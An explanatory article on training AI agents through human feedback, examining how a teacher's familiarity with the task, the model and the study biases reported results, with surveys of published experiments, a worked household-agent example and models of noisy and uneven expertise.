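# Expert and Non-Expert Human Feedback in Interactive Agent Training: How the Teacher's Familiarity Biases Evaluation

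## How does a person train an agent through feedback, and what can that person know in advance?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another. It may move a robot arm, work through a website or type commands in a simulated kitchen. Many current agents run on a large language model, which reads a description of the situation and writes the next action. In interactive agent training, a teacher, which can be a person or a program, watches the agent work and gives feedback that changes its behaviour. This approach suits tasks for which nobody can fully specify good behaviour beforehand, such as tidying a house the way its owners like it.

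Teachers bring different knowledge to training, so an engineer who built the agent and a customer who bought it yesterday can respond differently to the same mistake. A study's success rate with the engineer may therefore not hold for the customer.

### The feedback loop

The agent attempts a task. The teacher observes the attempt, either as it happens or afterwards, and gives feedback. The agent, or the software around it, uses the feedback to change what the agent does next, and the cycle repeats.

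Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this loop down formally after a survey of 141 papers. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to collect a high numerical reward. The teacher's raw reaction, m, can be a button press, a slider position or a sentence. A translation step, φ, turns it into something that a learning algorithm can use:

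φ: m → (T, r)

Here T is the stretch of behaviour that the feedback concerns and r is a value for it. From many such pairs, the software estimates the reward the teacher has in mind, and the agent learns to score well on that estimate. The translation can lose information. For example, a simple φ for language is a sentiment classifier that maps a sentence to −1, 0 or +1, so a careful explanation of a mistake and a bare complaint may both become −1. Metz and colleagues also include the teacher's state in the formalism, including knowledge and tiredness, so two people can watch the same behaviour and produce different values of m.

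An agent that runs on a language model can read a teacher's comments directly. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used a feedback loop for mathematics, programming and puzzles. A student model attempts a problem and an automatic check decides whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, a teacher model comments and the student tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it has privileged information that the student lacks, such as a reference solution or the results of hidden tests. With this information in advance, a teacher can give useful feedback on problems with checkable answers even when it is no more capable than its student.

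The last step of the loop is easy to misread because an agent that succeeds on its third attempt may have used the teacher's comments or may only have needed more attempts. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) lists resampling, format corrections and additional computation among the ways accuracy can rise over several turns without useful feedback.

### Forms of feedback

The simplest feedback is approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down, or a score from one to five. In a comparison, the teacher picks the better of two attempts. Developers who tune language models on human preferences mostly rely on comparisons.

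Corrections and demonstrations both show the agent what to do, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines them differently. In a correction, the teacher makes a change, Δξ, to a stretch of the agent's behaviour, ξ, and only has to prefer the result, ξ + Δξ, to the original. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the whole task without building on anything the agent did, and the performance is usually assumed to be optimal by the teacher's own standards.

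A teacher can give all these forms of feedback in free-form language. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, observed that most earlier research on learning from language had assumed a particular kind of input, such as commands. They let people write whatever they wanted, and all three artificial learners they tested learned from it. *LLF-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for learning from language, divides such feedback into performance (how well the agent is doing), explanation (why) and suggestion (what to do instead). One sentence may contain any mixture of these.

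Some forms of feedback take the teacher more effort than others. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes ratings and rankings as easy to collect but unspecific, and edits as highly informative but laborious. It also divides people into "lazy" users, who give little more than a verdict, and "informative" users, who explain, demonstrate or take over part of the task. This division doesn't explain why someone contributes little. A user who only clicks thumbs down may be short of time, or may not know what the agent should have done.

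The form of feedback also limits how much of the teacher's knowledge can reach the agent. If a professional cook and a first-time user both notice a mistake and each has only a thumbs-down button, the agent receives the same signal from both. The cook can still give better feedback by noticing mistakes that the other person misses. If both can write freely, their messages can also differ, so prior knowledge probably matters more. This is an inference from how the forms of feedback work, and it needs to be measured.

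### Where the effect of feedback stays

Feedback can take effect in three places. The most immediate is the current context, the text a language model is processing as it works. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. In one of its examples, an agent failed a household task after writing a false statement in one of its thoughts. When a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent succeeded. The edits did not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, so their effect lasts only as long as the edited text stays in the context.

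A stored memory lasts longer. The agent in *MemHarness* (2026) can search a bank of past experiences from similar tasks, and is instructed to do so when it is unsure how to proceed. A teacher's comment saved in a bank like this can reach the agent again in a later task, but only if the agent's search finds it.

Feedback can also change the weights. In *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a large model with privileged information wrote corrections for a smaller agent's failed attempts, and the researchers trained the smaller model on them over four rounds. After this training, the agent does not need the corrections in its context. The three places can overlap. *HeMeR* (2026) describes an agent that keeps part of its memory in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, with separate ones for bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Klissarov and colleagues combine context and weights on purpose.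 The student uses comments within a conversation, and later training changes its weights so that it uses future comments better.

Whose knowledge matters once the system is in use depends on whether feedback is stored in the agent's weights or only in the current context. A company can have specialists correct an agent for a month, store the result in the weights and sell the agent to people who will never teach it anything. In that case, specialists are the right teachers for an experiment. If the product instead relies on each customer's comments in the current context, the customers are the teachers, and an experiment with specialists doesn't test the people who will teach the agent.

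### Task, model and study familiarity

A teacher can have three kinds of knowledge in advance. Task familiarity is knowledge of the task's rules, its solution and the mistakes that learners usually make. Model familiarity is knowledge of what the model inside the agent can do, how it fails and which wording it follows. Study familiarity is knowledge of the experiment, such as the hypothesis, the scoring rule or which method is under test.

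A person can know a task well without knowing the model being trained on it, or the reverse. A chef may never have used a language model, and an engineer who has learned from months of logs that the model loses track of long instructions may be unable to tell a good sauce from a split one. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, make this distinction for machine learning in general, separating technical experts, such as data scientists, from experts in a field, such as doctors, lawyers and social workers. A radiologist can label X-ray scans or point out the region that matters without knowing anything about the model, but in their account a practitioner turns that advice into a change to the data, the training objective or the model's parameters. A person who types comments to a language agent usually has no such intermediary,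 so either the person has to phrase the comments so that the model can use them, or the model has to cope with whatever the person writes.

The effect of feedback can depend on the particular model. Klissarov and colleagues asked two leading commercial models to "be concise" after each had produced a long explanation. One rewrote the explanation more briefly. The other promised to keep its answers concise from then on but left the explanation as it was. Someone who had worked with the second model would probably have asked it to rewrite its last answer in two sentences. Knowing more about the subject of the explanation would not have helped.

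Study familiarity is harder to notice because it need not show in the content of a message. According to *AutoPlan* (2023), ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through typed commands, counts a task as a success if the agent reaches the goal state. A teacher who knows this can ignore an inefficient route and comment only on errors that affect the score. A teacher who knows which of two methods the researchers invented might unintentionally try harder with that one. People can also have study familiarity without any other kind, for instance when the instructions to paid participants explain the scoring.

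An expert teacher has high task familiarity and high model familiarity. A non-expert teacher lacks special knowledge of the task, the model or both, and researchers who use the term "non-expert" should specify which. People who build an agent and then teach it in their own experiment often have all three kinds of familiarity, so it is difficult to tell which kind helped.

### An invented example: the dirty mug

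The following episode is invented, but its commands follow the grammar of *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The agent's task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. It finds a dirty mug on the counter and puts it in the machine without washing it, so the task remains incomplete. Three teachers see this, and each writes a different message.

| Feedback | What the teacher has to know | What the agent still has to work out |
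|---|---|---|
| "Wrong." | The goal, and that the mug is dirty | What the mistake was and how to repair it |
| "Rinse the mug first." | The missing step and where it belongs | How to get the mug to a sink, and which command washes it |
| "Take mug 1 from coffeemachine 1, go to sinkbasin 1, clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1." | The commands and object names, and that this agent does better with literal commands | How to finish the task with the clean mug |

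"Wrong" requires a little task familiarity and no model familiarity. "Rinse the mug first" requires more task familiarity, of a kind nearly every adult has. The exact command requires both task and model familiarity. Its grammar is a rule of the environment, so knowing it counts as task familiarity, though people don't learn it from washing dishes. The teacher spells everything out because of model familiarity, expecting this agent to have trouble with "rinse" but to copy a literal command correctly. None of the messages requires study familiarity.

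This mistake is plausible because ALFWorld's command for washing is "clean", while "rinse" and "wash" are both on the list of verbs that people used to describe goals but that the training templates lacked. An agent that types "rinse mug 1" gets the reply "Nothing happens". As *TALES* (2025) explains, ALFWorld gives this reply both when it does not recognise a command and when the action is impossible, so the agent cannot tell whether it chose the wrong word or is standing in the wrong place. *AutoPlan* found the replies too primitive and used versions rewritten by hand to include possible causes. The rewriting added human knowledge of the environment to the feedback, although no person was teaching the agent at the time.

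Shridhar and colleagues measured the effect of wording differences similar to that between "rinse" and "clean". They trained an agent on goals in template wording and then gave it goals in people's own words. Across all task types, success fell from 19% to 8% in rooms the agent knew from training and from 10% to 3% in new rooms. On cleaning tasks, success fell from 32% to 18% in known rooms but stayed at 22% in new ones. The test concerned the wording of goals, so it applies to feedback only by analogy. The agent also dates from 2020, and a current language model has far less trouble with synonyms.

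Many recent set-ups also give the agent the command grammar. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten command patterns, including "clean [object] with [object]", and the agent in *HeMeR* chooses at each step from a list of about 30 admissible commands. When the agent has such a list, a teacher who says "rinse the mug first" may do as well as one who gives the exact command. How much a teacher gains from knowing the exact command therefore depends on the agent and on what its designers show it.

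### A result with one teacher, read as a property of the method

Suppose a researcher teaches the household agent with exact commands, the agent then completes nine mug tasks out of ten, and the paper reports that the feedback method achieves 90%. That result depends partly on the researcher's knowledge of the grammar and the model, but a reader will take it to describe the method and expect a similar result in other kitchens with other teachers. The claim needs to hold for the target users, the people who would teach the agent in its intended use. If they would write "rinse the mug first" and obtain a smaller gain, the difference between their gain and the researcher's is the familiarity bias.

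Results can depend heavily on who teaches the agent. In *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents*, Chhibber and Law (2021) had sixty paid online workers each teach their own copy of a chatbot to sort news articles into four categories. Teachers named words that did or did not fit a category, and could test the chatbot whenever they liked. When the classifier had no prior training on labelled articles, it started at about 20%. Some of the most successful teachers raised it to around 70%, while it fell to 10% with the least successful. An experimenter who recruited only teachers like the first group would have reported a large benefit, and one who recruited only teachers like the second would have reported harm, even though the software was the same.

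These results do not show that familiarity caused the spread in scores. Participants' backgrounds had no significant effect on the score, and none of the sixty had built the system. Scores were higher for participants who talked with the chatbot more and tested it more often. Testing may have given them model familiarity by showing them how their chatbot behaved, or the more diligent teachers may have tested more. The learner was also a word-counting classifier, far simpler than a current language agent.

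The edited thoughts in *ReAct* raise the same question on a smaller scale. The paper presents the episode as a sign that people could steer agents with much less effort by changing a couple of thoughts instead of typing tens of actions, but it does not identify the person who made the edits. That person had to find the false sentence at step 17 of the log and see that a hint at step 23 would put the agent back on course. This is probably much easier for someone who has read many such logs than for the owner of the house.

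## Who gives the feedback in published experiments?

Researchers differ widely in how fully they describe their teachers. *ReAct* does not identify the person who edited the agent's thoughts, while other papers report how many teachers there were, how old they were and what instructions they received. The eleven studies compared here date from 2009 to 2026. They are a hand-picked sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often researchers teach their own agents.

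The older studies mostly use key presses or menu choices. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person presses keys to approve or disapprove of what an agent has just done. The agent learns to predict this approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. They tested it on Tetris and on Mountain Car, where a car has to reach the top of a hill as fast as possible. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended the method to deep neural networks and an Atari bowling game that the agent sees only as screen images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested another key-press method, Deep COACH, in the 3D game Minecraft, where an agent had to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room. In *Deep reinforcement learning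 from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) let people choose up to 100 early actions for a simulated robot arm that was learning to sort objects by shape and colour.

In the later studies, people mostly teach with words. In *NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4 broke an instruction such as "cook the steak" into steps and turned each step into a mathematical goal for a robot arm's controller. A person could comment on the plan or write the steps in the model's place. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asked people to describe in a few words what an image classifier got wrong. It used both non-expert and expert teachers, though its learner is not an agent. *Revision-Based Learning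 from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected feedback on finished websites built by coding agents and used it to retrain the agents' models. The remaining studies in the sample are the chatbot study by Chhibber and Law, the work of Klissarov and colleagues, and *ReAct*.

| Study | Teachers | What the teachers knew beforehand | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
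| Knox and Stone, 2009 | AI students and post-docs; for Tetris, also people outside computer science | Strategy tips and practice; for Mountain Car, they first drove the car themselves | Game reward (Tetris); time to the goal (Mountain Car) |
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 2017 | Contractors, in the first set of experiments | A task description of one or two sentences | The task's own reward, hidden from the agent |
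| Warnell and colleagues, 2017 | Nine people per method; background not stated | Two games played and ten minutes of practice, with questions allowed | Game score |
| Arumugam and colleagues, 2019 | Two of the authors | The task, the algorithm and the purpose of the study | Reward hidden from the agent; for the patrol, measurements of its path |
| Moreira and colleagues, 2020 | Eleven people aged 16 to 24 | Little about AI, but the researchers explained how to solve the task | Reward from the simulated environment |
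| Chhibber and Law, 2021 | Sixty paid online workers | None had built the system; all could test the chatbot at any time | The chatbot's score at sorting articles |
| *ReAct*, 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | Completion of a household task |
| Ismail and colleagues, 2024 | Two "expert" people in place of the planner; writer of the single feedback message not stated | Field of expertise not stated | Set criteria for each task |
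| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | 26 non-experts; an expert annotator for one dataset | Non-experts saw examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers | Accuracy on the worst-performing groups of images |
| Klissarov and colleagues, 2026 | A language model | A reference solution or the results of hidden tests | Automatic check of the answer |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 24 participants in an online study | Each had used 15 of the websites, with one assigned task on each | Task completion by a computer-use agent; votes of six annotators |

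Only Arumugam and colleagues state that authors did the teaching. In five other studies, the teachers were contractors, paid online workers or other recruits. Their status alone is a poor guide to their familiarity because researchers prepared them very differently.

### What recruits learned before they taught

The contractors in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* read only one or two sentences about a task before judging several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. They spent three to five seconds on each pair.

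Moreira and colleagues went much further in preparing their participants, who had no significant exposure to AI and were unfamiliar with simulated robots. Participants read an introduction to the experiment and the "expected results", heard how to solve the task, and learned to use the interface. This was meant to give them an equal understanding at the start and let them spend their time advising the agent instead of exploring. These teachers therefore lacked model familiarity but had high task familiarity. They may also have had some study familiarity, if the "expected results" meant the outcome of the experiment and not just a correctly sorted table.

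With these teachers, the agents collected about 59% more reward over the course of training than agents that learned alone. Whether ordinary users would get the same gain depends on what they already know. The briefing taught participants an arbitrary rule about which shapes and colours belong on which table. Someone who teaches a robot at home already knows where the cups go, so for such users the briefing only gave participants equivalent knowledge. Users who are new to the task would lack that knowledge, so the measured gain is probably too high for them.

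Knox and Stone also gave their teachers instructions on how to teach, which they published. They suggested that Tetris trainers punish unwanted habits and, if a desired move was rare, withhold praise until it appeared and then reward it heavily. Mountain Car trainers drove the car until they knew what a near-optimal strategy looked like. They also read that the agent learns best when feedback is consistent and comes very shortly after an action. Through this advice, the designers of the learner passed on some of their own familiarity with the model. In an email to AI students and post-docs, the experimenter offered vodka or a dinner to whoever trained the best Tetris player, and joked that competitors from outside computer science "probably can't put up a fight". The joke suggests that the experimenter expected background to matter, but it is not evidence about novices.

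Knox and Stone conclude from their Tetris and Mountain Car experiments that lay users can train TAMER agents. Some of the Tetris trainers came from outside computer science, but the published Mountain Car instructions are addressed only to AI students and post-docs. Warnell and colleagues also say their method, Deep TAMER, lets non-experts train agents, but they do not describe their trainers' backgrounds. Six of the nine people who used it trained an agent that bowled better than they did. This is good evidence that a teacher need not play a game well to teach it, but weaker evidence about people who start without practice and have no experimenter to ask.

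### Experts as teachers

Ismail and colleagues compared three levels of human help: none, one message about the plan, and a person writing every step in place of the planner. The robot did best when a person wrote the steps. Two people did this, with five runs each. The paper calls them experts, but it is unclear whether they were experts in the tasks, in robotics or in the system itself. This matters because a second language model turns each step into mathematics, and someone who knows that model can phrase the steps to suit it. Ismail and colleagues also describe the interface as intuitive, but the only users they describe are these two experts, so they have not shown that newcomers would find it intuitive.

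Lee and colleagues first had non-experts correct classifiers on two standard datasets, and accuracy on the worst-performing groups of images rose by 17.1% on average. To explore how large the gains could become, they then had an expert annotator work on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. The annotator found 31 groups of images on which the classifier did badly, and retraining raised average accuracy on them from 21.1% to 28.7%. The abstract does not mention the expert, though the introduction does, so someone who reads only the abstract could credit both results to non-experts. The datasets also differed, so comparing the two gains does not measure the effect of expertise.

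Arumugam and colleagues are the most explicit about the limits of their choice of teachers. They leave untrained users to future work and say they wanted to show the possible benefits of this kind of training, not to argue that most users would succeed. But their abstract begins with the need for agents that non-expert users can teach, and those users are very different from the two people who taught the agent.

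Li and colleagues name their small group of participants as a limitation and note that written feedback varies with people's experience, motivation and ability to explain a problem. They acknowledge that expert reviews could have been more systematic, but they wanted feedback that end users might realistically give. Training on the participants' written comments lowered task completion from 78.8% to 75.5% for one model and raised it from 83.7% to 86.4% for the other. The researchers also used a video model to infer what had gone wrong from recordings of the same participants. Training on those critiques raised completion to 84.8% and 90.8%, respectively. Users' behaviour may reveal problems that they fail to put into words, although the video model also produced more critiques (585) than the participants wrote (341).

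The other papers, by Ismail and colleagues, Warnell and colleagues, and Moreira and colleagues, do not discuss the choice of teachers as a limitation. Ismail and colleagues list other limitations, including unverified safety constraints and the robot's limited use of vision.

Most of the studies measure success independently of the teacher's opinion, for example with a game score or a hidden reward. The six annotators who compared websites for Li and colleagues did not know which feedback had shaped each one. These safeguards prevent teachers from evaluating the agents they trained, but teachers can still try harder with a method they favour.

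### Why researchers teach their own agents

Human teaching takes a lot of time, even in small experiments. Arumugam and colleagues compared three algorithms in 24 training sessions, with five trials per algorithm on one task and three on the other. If each session took the 10 to 15 minutes that Deep COACH needed, the teaching would take four to six hours in total. They also did a warm-up run before each session and left several hours between trials to reduce bias. An author can fit this schedule around other work, but a recruited participant would have to return many times.

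Recruits also cost money, and researchers need them again whenever the design changes. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Warnell and colleagues tested a single game and chose most of the algorithm's settings by intuition, because large amounts of human interaction data were hard to obtain. Universities often require an ethics review before researchers recruit participants, which can add delay.

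Early prototypes can be too awkward for outsiders to use. The TAMER email told AI students to start two programs from the command line on a department computer and to keep the right window on top, or the agent would not receive their feedback. Someone who built the system will probably notice when a key press has not registered, but a newcomer may not. The agent's failure to learn would then look like a failure of the method.

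In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) reviewed 19 papers from visualisation and human-computer interaction, fields in which they expected researchers to look beyond the algorithm. Ten contained user studies and nine contained case studies or usage scenarios. Boukhelifa and colleagues report that controlled user studies are hard to run because of confounding factors, including what participants already know. Their summary table classifies the systems by type of feedback, evaluation method and metric, but not by who the users were.

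### When authors are sufficient

Authors are suitable teachers when a paper claims only that learning is possible. In Deep COACH, two trainers taught an agent to find its goal from raw images with fewer than 100 feedback signals, and one success by anyone is enough to show that this can happen. A failure with expert teachers can also be informative, because if people who understand the algorithm cannot correct the agent, newcomers probably cannot either. For example, the older COACH algorithm, which Arumugam and colleagues ran for comparison, sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change it.

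Authors are not sufficient as trainers when the claim is about how much feedback users need or which method works best for them. Arumugam and colleagues set the assumed delay between an action and the trainer's response to a value that worked for "our domain and trainers". They slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react, and they tuned the other settings informally over a long period. The paper mentions no other trainers, so the same two authors presumably taught the competing agents as well. A newcomer might react more slowly, need many more signals, or do better with Deep TAMER. Arumugam and colleagues propose a follow-up study in which non-experts train agents using Deep COACH and Deep TAMER, to compare the methods on ease of training and trainer satisfaction as well as agent performance.

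## How does knowing the task change the feedback?

Task familiarity can improve feedback even when the teacher isn't familiar with the model or the study. A teacher who knows the task notices more errors, labels them more accurately and can say what to do instead. Suppose a household agent puts a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, where it will rust. Someone who has never owned such a pan may notice nothing and stay silent, or say the action was right if the software asks. Someone who suspects a problem may still not know to tell the agent to wash the pan by hand and dry it at once.

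Researchers have measured each of these abilities in people, though mostly outside agent training. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) is about the ability to notice.

Annotators in one study had to tell AI-written articles from human ones. In a pilot with five people, only the one who edited AI-generated text every day was highly accurate. The researchers then recruited ten writers and editors who often used language models. Only five of them passed a trial of five articles, and four of those five also passed the full set of 60. Experience therefore helped but did not guarantee success. Because the task itself required knowing how language models write, the result cannot separate familiarity with the task from familiarity with the models.

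*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models on a labelling task, deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Online workers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who declared none were right 69.0%. Local students with language expertise reached 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The paper's explanation is that workers probably did not think of linguistics when the recruitment platform asked about "English language" expertise. The students may also have been more attentive, so knowledge may not account for the whole gap. Still, a study that groups teachers by self-reported expertise could miss a real effect.

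People who know what to do can't always put it into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked inexperienced tutors to reply to children's mistakes in mathematics. Some tutors first read a three-step guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with expert tutors, while others read a guide that GPT-4o had written from conversations that included experts' replies. Between 85 and 99 people remained in each condition. The guides drawn from experts' replies narrowed the gap between novices' and experts' scores more than the interview guide did, which suggests that the experts' stated rules left out part of their skill. GPT-4o also scored the tutors' replies, though experienced tutors checked a sample. The study did not measure whether children learned more. If the result carries over to training agents,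 an expert's demonstration may contain knowledge that the same expert's comments lack.

### A model of uneven expertise

A teacher can be reliable about pans and unreliable about laundry. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this into a formal model of comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂. The probability that a teacher picks σ₁ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(β(σ₁, σ₂) · r(σ₁)) / [exp(β(σ₁, σ₂) · r(σ₁)) + exp(β(σ₁, σ₂) · r(σ₂))]

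Here r is the true reward and β is the "rationality" parameter, which sets how reliably the teacher's choice follows that reward. Earlier methods used one β for all teachers. In this model, each teacher has a separate β function, whose value depends on the two stretches the teacher is comparing.

Dividing the top and bottom by the first term gives a simpler form:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(σ₁) − r(σ₂)]))

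Suppose washing the pan by hand has a reward of 3 and putting it in the dishwasher has a reward of 2. A cook with β = 3 picks the better behaviour with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. A newcomer with β = 0.3 picks it about 57% of the time, and someone with β = 0 picks at random. The cook also drops to 57% if the rewards differ by only 0.1. A few wrong answers therefore don't show that a teacher lacks knowledge, because the two rewards may have been close.

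Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the model with four simulated teachers, each with a different speciality. They trained PEBBLE, an algorithm that estimates a reward from comparisons, to balance a pole on a cart or make a two-legged figure walk. When the software chose a teacher at random for each comparison, the average final reward was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always chose the teacher with the highest β for that comparison, the averages rose to 756 and 890.

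Each average comes from five runs. The balancing scores varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 330 in both conditions, so the walking result is more convincing. The software also had direct access to each teacher's β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people, so the gain shows how much perfect information about every teacher's expertise would help in these tasks.

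The model also treats missing knowledge as noise. In the model, a teacher with β above zero picks the better behaviour more often than not, so errors average out over many comparisons. But someone who firmly believes that cast iron belongs in the dishwasher will make the same mistake every time, and collecting more comparisons won't correct it.

### Wrong, missing and misleading feedback

When a teacher can only answer "right" or "wrong", an error rate of 50% makes the feedback worthless. Suppose the software thinks there is a 30% chance that an action is right, and the teacher approves of it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

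0.3(1 − e) / [0.3(1 − e) + 0.7e]

where e is the teacher's error rate. With 10% errors, the probability rises to 79%. With 30% errors, it rises to 50%. With 50% errors, it stays at 30%, because the teacher would have been just as likely to approve of a wrong action.

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) simulated such errors in two tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. In some conditions, the simulated teacher also made gestures that indicated the correct next action, but the robot had to work out what each gesture meant. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of the training sessions succeeded. The information column is a separate calculation, 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), that assumes both answers are equally likely beforehand.

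| Wrong feedback | Information per answer | Sorting: feedback only | Sorting: with gestures | Maze: feedback only | Maze: with gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 503 | 103 | 393 | 39 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 892 | 142 | 871 | 47 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 4,065 | 643 | 5,681 | 135 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No success | No success | No success | 997 of 1,000 sessions failed |

When the feedback was correct, gestures showing the robot what to do instead cut the number of steps by about 80% in sorting and 90% in the maze. When half the feedback was wrong, even correct gestures were not enough for the robot to learn the task, because it used the feedback to learn what the gestures meant.

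Najar and colleagues also tested a teacher whose feedback was always correct but covered only some combinations of situation and action, roughly like a person who overlooks certain errors. When feedback covered 90% of the combinations, 784 of 1,000 sorting sessions failed to reach the four-step solution. When feedback covered every combination but was wrong 10% of the time, every session reached it. Later feedback can outweigh a random error, but it doesn't help with combinations the teacher always skips. When the robot also received a reward from the task itself, only 58 sessions with incomplete feedback failed.

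Misleading advice can be worse than no advice. When half the gestures were wrong and all the feedback was correct, sorting took 1,011 steps and the maze 1,756, compared with 503 and 393 without gestures. A teacher who can recognise a mistake but often misjudges how to correct it may therefore do better to give feedback without advice.

Gestures also did better in a test with a real robot. They cut average training time on the more complex version of the sorting task from 67 to 31 minutes, over four sessions per method. The teacher was Najar, who had helped design the method, so this test does not show how well a newcomer would use the gestures.

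### Do better performers teach better?

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, used artificial teachers to test whether the best performer of a task is also the best choice to teach it. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way, and could finish by a short route or a long one. The researchers trained 100 agents alone for 3,000 episodes each, then looked for good teachers among them.

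One candidate, the "specialist", had mostly used the short route and collected a total reward of 333. Another, the "polymath", had explored both routes about equally and collected −13. Each then taught 100 new agents by suggesting actions in about a quarter of the situations. The specialist's agents did only slightly better than agents without a teacher, while the polymath's learned faster and reached a higher reward. The new agents often strayed from the short route, and the specialist had learned little about what to do off it.

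The polymath was familiar with more of the task, so this result is not evidence against the value of knowledge in a teacher. It shows that a performance score can fail to measure the knowledge that teaching requires. However, the comparison used one representative of each type, and both were programs. The result complements the finding by Warnell and colleagues that most of their trainers taught an agent to bowl better than they bowled themselves.

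Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the advice was correct. When 80% of it was correct, pupils did about as well as agents that learned alone, and at 95% they did about as well as pupils with perfect advice. Advice therefore had to be much more accurate to help than the feedback in the experiments by Najar and colleagues, where robots still learned when 30% of it was wrong. One reason is that the cleaning robot carried out the suggested action, and a single bad action could end the attempt. Cruz and colleagues also compared their pupils with agents that learned from the task's reward, so advice had to improve on what the reward alone could teach.

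Studies of people advising other people point in a similar direction. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In one, described in *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice* (Association for Psychological Science), 100 people played a word game and wrote advice for later players. Another 2,085 people then played, either with advice from a randomly chosen adviser or without any. Advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. The best players wrote more suggestions, and recipients believed that this advice had helped them more. A study with darts found a similar pattern.

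These advisers wrote their tips without watching the recipients play, so the studies test whether good performers can say what to do, not whether they are better at noticing and labelling other people's errors. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that recipients might also have gained more from long advice with more time to use it.

Research on schools suggests one way knowledge can distort a teacher's judgement. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which teachers ranked mathematics problems by how difficult they thought students would find them. Students solved more than half of the problems in words but fewer than 30% of the equations. The 39 high-school teachers expected the equations to be easier, and their ranking had no relation to the students' results (τ = 0, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings).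 The ranking by the 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, was close to the students' results (τ = 0.733). Nathan and colleagues call an expert's failure to see a learner's difficulties the expert blind spot.

The two groups also taught children of different ages, which could explain some of the difference. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, partly address this problem by studying 48 trainee teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, whatever their programme or teaching plans.

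Expertise can also affect how teachers mark answers. Van Dooren, Verschaffel and Onghena (2002), in *The Impact of Preservice Teachers' Content Knowledge*, found that future secondary-school teachers preferred algebra both in their own work and in students' solutions. An expert who teaches an agent might similarly mark down a valid but unfamiliar method.

A related bias is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. *TSConnect* (2025), which reviews research on it, reports that instructors often overestimate how familiar students are with a subject. Suggested causes include relying on one's own expertise and having too little evidence of what students know. Teachers may not overestimate agents in the same way, because an agent may not find the same things difficult as a child does. Whether a teacher judges the agent's abilities correctly also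 depends on model familiarity.

### Weighting teachers by reliability

If neither job titles nor performance scores identify good trainers, software can try to estimate each trainer's reliability from their feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) compare each trainer's feedback with what the agent has learned from the task's own reward to estimate C, the probability that the trainer is right.

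In their formula, where C is the probability that the trainer's feedback is right, each extra approval of an action multiplies the odds in its favour by C / (1 − C). If the trainer is right 90% of the time, approval multiplies the odds by 9. At 50%, the factor is 1, so approval has no effect. At 20%, the factor is ¼, so approval counts as evidence against the action. A trainer who is right 20% of the time is therefore as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the software uses the correct C for each.

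Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose reliability ranged from 20% to 90%. The reliability estimates converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did alone or with software that assumed 80% reliability for everyone. But the method gives each trainer a single average reliability, so it would trust the cook equally on pans and laundry. Yamagata and colleagues leave separate estimates for different situations to future work.

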